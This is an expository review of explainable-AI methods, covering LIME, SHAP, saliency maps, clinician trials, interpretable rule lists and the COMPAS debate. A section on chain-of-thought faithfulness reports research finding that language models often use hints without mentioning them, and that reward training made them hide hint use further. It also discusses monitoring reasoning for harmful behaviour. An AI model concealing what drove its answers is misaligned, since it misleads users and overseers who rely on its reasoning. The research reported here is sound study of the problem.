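Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of altered copies with some parts removed at random, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This linear model is a local surrogate, because it stands in for the black box only near that one case. LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

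$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black box, *z* is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the list of parts that remain in it. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original case *x*. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting the number of parts in the explanation, which consists of the surrogate's weights.

Rudin and colleagues, like LIME, search for an interpretable model by minimizing a loss plus a penalty. Their loss measures disagreement with the correct answers, whereas LIME's measures disagreement with the black box. A good LIME surrogate therefore reproduces the black box's mistakes, which is what someone looking for errors needs.

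Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorts messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The classifier was right for 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

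The worse classifier scored higher on the held-out test, but people recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, usually picked the better one after seeing explanations for both. Others improved the worse classifier by marking words for removal, in three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total. These are good results for LIME, but the task suited it because the cues were single words that any reader could see were irrelevant.

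LIME can't describe a cue that doesn't correspond to one of the parts it divides an input into. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of patches can explain. The subtle differences in image processing that Zech and colleagues suspected in hospital X-rays would pose the same difficulty. Chance also affects the explanations, because LIME draws its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

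### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed using them to explain predictions, under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for this case and a baseline prediction. Feature *i* receives the credit

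$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. If we reveal the features one by one in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The credit is therefore the average change in the output when feature *i* is revealed.

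Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive credits with three properties: the baseline and the credits sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Even with these properties, different models can get the same explanation.

Suppose one model raises an alarm only if a patient has both a fever ($x_1$) and low blood pressure ($x_2$), and another raises it if she has either. Both models output 0 (no alarm) for a baseline patient with neither sign and 1 (alarm) for a patient with both. To get from the baseline to the second patient, the signs can be switched on in either order.

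| Order | "$x_1$ AND $x_2$": credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ | "$x_1$ OR $x_2$": credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two models get the same explanation. If the doctor then learns that the thermometer was faulty and the patient has no fever, the first model's alarm should stop and the second's should continue, but she can't tell from the credits which model she has. A patient with only a fever would show her which it is, because only the second model raises an alarm in that case. So someone can learn more about the model by examining several well-chosen cases than by seeing the explanation for one patient.

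Whether a doctor finds an error also depends on which patients' explanations she reads. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose asthma has a weight of −1 in a pneumonia model and 10% of patients have it. The explanation for a patient with asthma then assigns asthma −0.9, which a doctor would probably find alarming. For every other patient it assigns asthma +0.1, which looks negligible.

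The exact calculation also takes too long for most models. The pneumonia data has 46 features, which form about 70 trillion subsets, so software normally estimates the credits from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The simplest map shows the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score *S* for a class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM measures the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network, discarding negative values along the way. Integrated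 gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes step by step from a blank baseline to the original.

The gradient can be zero for a cause that is already having its full effect. The OR alarm can be written as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. When both signs are present, a slight change in either makes no difference, so both gradients are zero even though the signs are the only reason for the alarm. Integrated gradients solves this by giving each sign 0.5. But it also gives each sign 0.5 in the AND alarm, written as $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so, like Shapley values, it doesn't distinguish the two alarms.

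Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph's map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

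Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can have perfect fidelity. If it did, it would equal the original model, and no one would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are, so they never know when to believe it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat the argument and conclude that an explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

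Ribeiro and colleagues accepted the premise two years before Rudin's paper, writing that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model. They asked only for local fidelity, which means matching the model's behaviour near the case in question. That can be enough for a stated purpose. For example, the people who compared the two religion classifiers only needed to know which words most influenced each classifier's predictions.

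An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. "The bank would have approved this loan if the applicant earned £2,000 more" may be exactly true of a model, but it could not replace the model. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against surrogates meant to reproduce the whole black box than against a limited statement that someone can check by rerunning the model.

However, approximations are poorly suited to finding unknown errors. Suppose a network gives sensible scores to 98% of patients and absurd scores to the 2% who were transferred from another hospital. A surrogate that describes only the sensible behavior agrees with the network on 98% of patients, so its fidelity is excellent by the usual measure, but it omits the errors the reader needed to find.

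A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Rudin points out that these features are correlated with race in American data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then hear that the model predicted his rearrest because he is black, even though the model didn't use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted COMPAS's scores with a linear model that included race, then concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

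Shapley values can lead to the same mistake, depending on how the software fills in unknown features. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. Both are 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, so the baseline is 0.5. For a patient with both at 1, the features share a credit of 0.5. SHAP defines *f(S)* as the expected prediction given the known features, so learning either feature first raises it from 0.5 to 1, and that feature gets the whole credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.25, so $x_2$ receives half the credit even though the model never uses it.

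Software often avoids this by treating the features as independent, which gives $x_2$ no credit. But it then has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. A more complicated model may give strange outputs for such inputs, because its training data included nothing like them.

### Tests with broken and flawed models

People can't tell whether a saliency map is faithful by looking at it, since nobody has an independent record of what the network computes. Researchers can test faithfulness by damaging a network or planting a flaw in it, because they then know how a faithful explanation should change.

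Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, hardly did. When the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

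The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. People easily mistake such a map for an explanation because they would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline. Integrated gradients was harder to judge because its maps looked similar to the originals after randomisation, but their positive and negative values no longer matched.

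Later work partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the test images. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check. When each image contains only one object, a good map may be hard to tell apart from an outline of that object.

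Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, because a map can respond to the network's weights without helping a person find a hidden shortcut.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's errors. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations that highlighted the background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked again without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway, but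 the increase from 12 to 25 is still large.

The students had some advantages that a hospital would lack. Snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant, and the cue was present in half of the photographs that mattered most. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed these advantages in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it switch its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

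The researchers compared saliency maps with two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a concept the user names, such as "stripes", affects the prediction. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it in images that contained it, saliency maps and concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they looked only at images without the cue, as someone who didn't know about it might, none of the methods could reliably distinguish flawed networks from sound ones. The maps also sometimes appeared to show reliance on a cue in networks that didn't use it.

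Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible cues, none of the explanations helped them detect the flaw. With a warning, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. These failures are compatible with LIME's success with the snow, because explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but are much less useful to someone who has no suspicion yet.

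Saliency maps can miss errors partly because they highlight only what is in the picture. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map of one of those sheep can't reveal the cause of the mistake, because the patch isn't in the picture. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to training images and mapping which pixels in those images had mattered.

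Other work suggests that better methods might find unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five cues in sound recordings, and their models came to rely on four. A program that searches for concepts recurring across many explanations clearly identified three of the four, but described the last, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It gave no false alarms for models without a shortcut.

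Pooling many explanations is sensible because no one has to guess which case to examine. But four learned cues are a small sample, and all were recognisable sounds. A faint difference between scanners may have no name that such a program could return. A more cautious approach is to use explanations to find possible cues and then test those cues by editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with COVID-19 X-rays.

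### Trials with clinicians

Doctors might do better than the participants in these experiments, since they know which parts of an X-ray matter. A randomised trial tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. All of them saw some predictions from a standard model and some from one the researchers had systematically biased. About half also saw image-based explanations. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows how much this changed with it.

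| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a real benefit, but even 7.2 points, the top of that range, would leave more than a third of the harm from the biased model.

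Explanations in words may work differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and three groups saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in different formats.

| Format of the advice | Advice correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists who followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
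|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points above those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them judge when the model was wrong. The last column partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw the ranked list, who followed it even when the first diagnosis was wrong. But they rejected wrong advice only about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis.

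The step-by-step advice was also correct more often, because asking a language model to reason in steps can change its answer. It was correct in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. One extra correct case could account for several of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

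That check is limited because it leaves fewer cases and drops those in which the advice made the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, still favoured the step-by-step format. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving radiologists this kind of advice from GPT-4, but weak evidence that the explanation, rather than the better answers, caused the benefit. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group in the trial.

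### Explanations that doctors like

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. The reviewers rated only eight of these studies as having a low risk of bias. The median study had ten evaluators, and some had only one. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome directly.

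| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians trusted the model more | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Explanations protected against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Doctors tend to say they understand and like explanations, but few researchers have tested whether explanations help them catch a model's errors. Greater trust in a model does harm when the model is wrong. In one of the six safety studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the model's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

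The better studies give more reason to doubt heat maps, by far the most common type of explanation. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the maps prompted were wrong. In an emergency department, 45 doctors saw predictions with GradCAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which fell outside their review because people had drawn the explanations. Heat maps, with or without numbers, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

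The two positive safety results came from designs that make doctors compare alternatives. One showed evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. It is plausible that such designs help, since a doctor who has to weigh two possibilities can't simply approve one. But the studies had only 10 and 16 readers, too few to count as low-risk under the review's rules. Clinicians' own reports can't settle the question either, because when researchers checked how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

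### The reasons language models give

A language model can describe its own reasoning in words. Many recent models are trained to write a chain of thought, a series of steps before the final answer. The model generates these steps in the same way as any other text, and they are not guaranteed to mention everything that influenced the answer, even though they read like a record of how the model reached it.

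To test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced a model's answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as the user's own guess or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently affected it. The share of these switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint is one measure of faithfulness, the term these researchers use for fidelity.

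In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% (reported in *Lie to Me*, Young, 2026). The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily complete. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

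The rate also depends on who or what decides that a passage counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences in rate are therefore weak evidence that the models really differ, but the gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to the classification method.

When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that can be fairly good or poor evidence that the hint had no effect, depending on how often the model acknowledges the hints that affect its answers. In Young's experiment, hints changed roughly 29% of answers. Suppose a model with that rate answers 1,000 questions with hints and never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it acknowledges 40% of the hints that did, it leaves 174 of the 290 influences unmentioned, so the hint influenced 20% of the 884 answers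 that don't mention it. If the model acknowledges 90%, the figure is 4%.

How often a model acknowledges a hint in its explanation also depends on the kind of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found DeepSeek-R1 acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who tested the model only with harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often it acknowledges helpful ones. Training may also make models more likely to use hints without mentioning them. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for answers that exploited a hint, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

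Users often see less of a model's output than the researchers did. In Young's data, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. Either way, a doctor who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

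Hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might be more faithful in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in more natural settings, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length generally gave more faithful explanations than others, but not entirely faithful ones.

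Young also describes a more hopeful view, that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring a model even if it isn't a perfect record. If harmful behaviour usually leaves some trace in the text, a monitor will catch many cases and miss some. This use is reasonable as long as nobody treats the absence of such traces as proof that the model's behaviour is harmless.

A model's stated reasons can help a doctor even when they don't reflect how it reached its diagnosis, because they are also claims about the patient. If GPT-4's reasoning mentions a shadow on the left lung, a radiologist can check the scan for the shadow. But if the diagnosis was based on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, she could confirm the shadow, agree with the diagnosis and never find out about the stamp.

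## What models built to be understood can and cannot offer

A radiologist using an interpretable model can read the calculation itself, so she doesn't have to wonder whether an explanation of the output matches how the model produced it. But a model simple enough to read may predict less accurately than a black box, and people who can read it may still fail to notice when it is wrong.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

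A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that searches for the best list. They ran it on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years, and it found three rules and a default:

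1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules})$$

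The constant λ sets how much a rule must lower the error for the program to add it. If λ is 0.01, Rudin explains, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. With 7,000 training cases, a rule would have to correct at least 70 mistakes.

There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and discards any that can no longer beat the best one found. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete list so far has three rules and an error of 33%, for a total of 0.36. Another list has two rules so far, and they misclassify 35% of the training cases. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a case determines its prediction. Every list that starts with these two rules will therefore total at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so CORELS can discard them all without examining each one. When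 no candidates remain, it has proved that no other list made from the same possible rules has a lower total. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Older methods choose conditions one by one without going back, and Rudin complains that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. CORELS's proof that a list is the best applies only to the training data and the chosen λ, and the best list can still be strange. This list predicts that a 20-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested again, but the prediction changes when he turns 21. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) do not recommend using a very similar CORELS list, but they value it because people can see what it does and criticise it.

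Scoring systems add up whole-number points for a few facts. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand, and criminologists have used them since at least 1928. The Burgess model of that year gave offenders points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant, so anyone who read it could see its prejudices.

Rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers is an easy way to make a scoring system, but it can ruin the model. If four features have weights of 0.4 and a fifth has a weight of 1.2, rounding removes the first four, although together they count for more than the fifth. Rudin and her colleagues therefore wrote a program, RiskSLIM, that searches directly for good whole-number weights. One of its models uses five terms to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years.

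### Additive models

Rule lists treat everyone in an age band alike, and scoring systems usually do too. An additive model allows risk to change smoothly. It computes a score

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

and converts it to a probability with the same formula as logistic regression. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how many points a feature adds at each of its values. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line. The terms $f_{ij}$ cover a few chosen pairs of features, for example if a fever adds more risk in old patients than in young ones, and a reader can view each as a coloured grid. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has this form. An explainable boosting machine is a version whose curves come from many small decision trees.

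Suppose such a model includes a blood test for kidney failure. Its curve rises steadily to +1.0 as the kidneys get worse, then drops to +0.2 for the worst results. Kidney failure doesn't become safer as it gets more severe, so a doctor reading the graph would suspect that the drop begins where hospitals start intensive treatment. For a patient in that range whose other terms add up to −2.2, the score is −2.0 and the predicted risk is 12%. If the doctor redraws the curve to stay at +1.0, the score rises to −1.2 and the predicted risk to 23%. Her edit adds 0.8 to the score of every patient in that range and changes no other scores, a correction she could not make so precisely in a neural network.

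The hospitals treated all the patients with such results, so the data don't show how high the curve should be, and the figure of +1.0 is her own judgement. The edited model will probably do slightly worse on a held-out test from the same hospitals, as would the pneumonia model without its asthma rule. The same pattern may affect another feature. If the model includes a drug that only intensively treated patients receive, the curve for that drug may still lower their predicted risk after she has repaired the one for the blood test.

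### COMPAS and its simple rivals

Rudin's main argument against COMPAS, the proprietary score that American courts use, is that the three CORELS rules predict arrests about as well on the Florida data. COMPAS takes in more than 130 facts about a defendant, and people make mistakes when they enter them. If they get 1% of entries wrong, independently, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

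$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

That figure covers the whole questionnaire, but most of the answers don't affect the risk score. COMPAS's owner, equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker concede that the score for violent crime depends on at most 26 of the items. The two counts probably differ because the score combines several subscales, each of which can be counted as one input or as up to a dozen questions.

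| What someone has to enter | Items | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, by Rudin's count | 130 | 73% |
| Items behind the violent-crime score | 26 | 23% |
| Age, sex and prior offences for the CORELS list | 3 | 3% |

A mistake in the short list can do more damage than one in COMPAS, but the defendant can more easily contest it. If a 30-year-old with three prior offences is recorded as having four, the list's prediction reverses, while one wrong answer among 26 may barely change a COMPAS score. But the defendant can see that the list counts four offences and object. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker, defendants in Wisconsin receive only a statement that the COMPAS calculation is proprietary. The company replies that every agency using COMPAS has full access to it, but that doesn't help the defendant.

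Secrecy has also misled researchers. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted COMPAS scores against age. The official guide gives an equation in which the score falls in a straight line as age rises, but the lowest scores at each age followed a curve. They argue that ProPublica's conclusion about race is invalid because it rested on a different assumption about age. The company answered that the equation was only an informal description. The researchers can't confirm their own reconstruction, which also rests on assumptions about a formula they have never seen.

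Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with a simple linear model and with people surveyed online. The linear model was nearly as accurate as COMPAS using two features, which were age and the number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In the survey, 400 people each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS.

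equivant objects that Dressel and Farid did not test the two-feature model on outside data. This is a fair point, and it applies to the CORELS list too. Both models learned from defendants in the county where researchers tested them, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use in many places. The comparisons are good evidence that Broward County could replace COMPAS with something simpler, but weaker evidence that the same three rules would work in Wisconsin.

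The result for laypeople depended on the experiment's design. Dressel and Farid told people after each answer whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with and without this feedback, and also asked about rearrest for violent crime, which is less common.

| Outcome | Share of defendants | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
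|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Rearrest for violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Laypeople did about as well as COMPAS on the original task but worse at predicting rearrest for violence, which is rarer. They overestimated that risk even though the researchers told them the base rate. The 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also be right 89% of the time.

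Lin and colleagues also used data on offenders from two other states, with ten additional risk factors such as employment and drug use. The added factors improved a logistic regression's ranking of offenders but hardly improved people's rankings. In one state, 58% of the offenders who later returned to prison were in the half that people ranked riskiest, and 80% were in the half that the regression ranked riskiest. So two features are not always enough, though the logistic regression that did better with more features is still a model people can read.

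### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Limiting a model's form can't lower the smallest error achievable on the training data, because the best model that satisfies the limit was also available without it. But a more flexible model may fit chance patterns in the training data, so a limited model may predict new cases just as well. Researchers disagree about how often it does.

Rudin claims that interpretable and black-box models often do not differ significantly in accuracy when the data are structured, that is, when they are tables of individually meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than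 changing the algorithm did. She writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box. She would like the law to forbid black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform.

*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (2019) takes the more cautious view that models that are easier to understand sometimes predict less accurately. This view and Rudin's can both be right, since she denies only that a trade-off is inevitable. Her experience comes from problems she chose to work on, but broader comparisons also support her view for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on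 twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, offer a theoretical reason to expect this. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss is within a margin θ of the loss of the best model, $f^*$:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set, the models that do nearly as well as the best one. If the set contains many models, some of them are likely to be simple. Suppose a class contains 5,000 simple models, scattered among the others as if at random. If one model in 1,000 is in the Rashomon set, the chance that the set includes no simple models is $0.999^{5000}$, or 0.7%. If only one in a million is in the set, that chance rises to 99.5%.

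This illustration's weak point is its assumption that simple models are scattered at random. Semenova and colleagues use another assumption for a similar purpose in their proofs, roughly that every complicated model has a simple one close to it. That is plausible for a table of medical features but implausible for photographs, where no classifier that uses five pixels behaves much like a good neural network. They also observe that standard algorithms perform about equally well on very many datasets. A developer who sees this has some reason to look for a simple model before settling for a black box. She still has to choose carefully among the near-best models, because they may behave differently on new data, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

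Noise in the data makes the Rashomon ratio larger, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023). This is partly because noise shrinks the differences in accuracy between models, so more of them fall within a given margin of the best. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 85%. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the better model agrees with 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the labels and the worse one with 64%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four.

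What this means for a buyer depends on where the noise comes from. If the flipped labels are recording mistakes, the first model is ten points better, and a test against those labels hides most of the difference. But if the outcomes involve that much luck, a better model can gain only four points. Rearrest is probably noisy in both ways, since it depends on chance and the police don't catch everyone who commits a crime.

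The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, shows that complexity can add little when outcomes are hard to predict. The organisers gave 160 teams data on thousands of American children from birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20% of the variance for two outcomes and about 5% for the other four. A regression with four variables chosen by a researcher did only slightly worse. This supports Rudin's claim, but the simple model nearly matched the complex ones because none of them predicted well. Either kind would have been a poor guide for an official trying to identify which children would struggle.

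Black-box models may be becoming more accurate than interpretable ones on some tables. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, predicted better than the leading tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A gain in average accuracy across many benchmarks doesn't show that any particular hospital would lose much accuracy by using an additive model, but it means comparisons from 2018 can't settle the question.

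Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) used pictures of birds to test the kind of network she prefers, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of typical examples. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. But a person can see only that the network rated two beaks as similar. The many layers that compute similarity are still a black box. For text, simple models that count words can sort documents, but nobody has built a model people can follow that answers questions as well as a large language model.

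### Whether readers catch a transparent model's mistakes

Even where a readable model is as accurate as a black box, its readability helps only if people use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. Participants who had a model all saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

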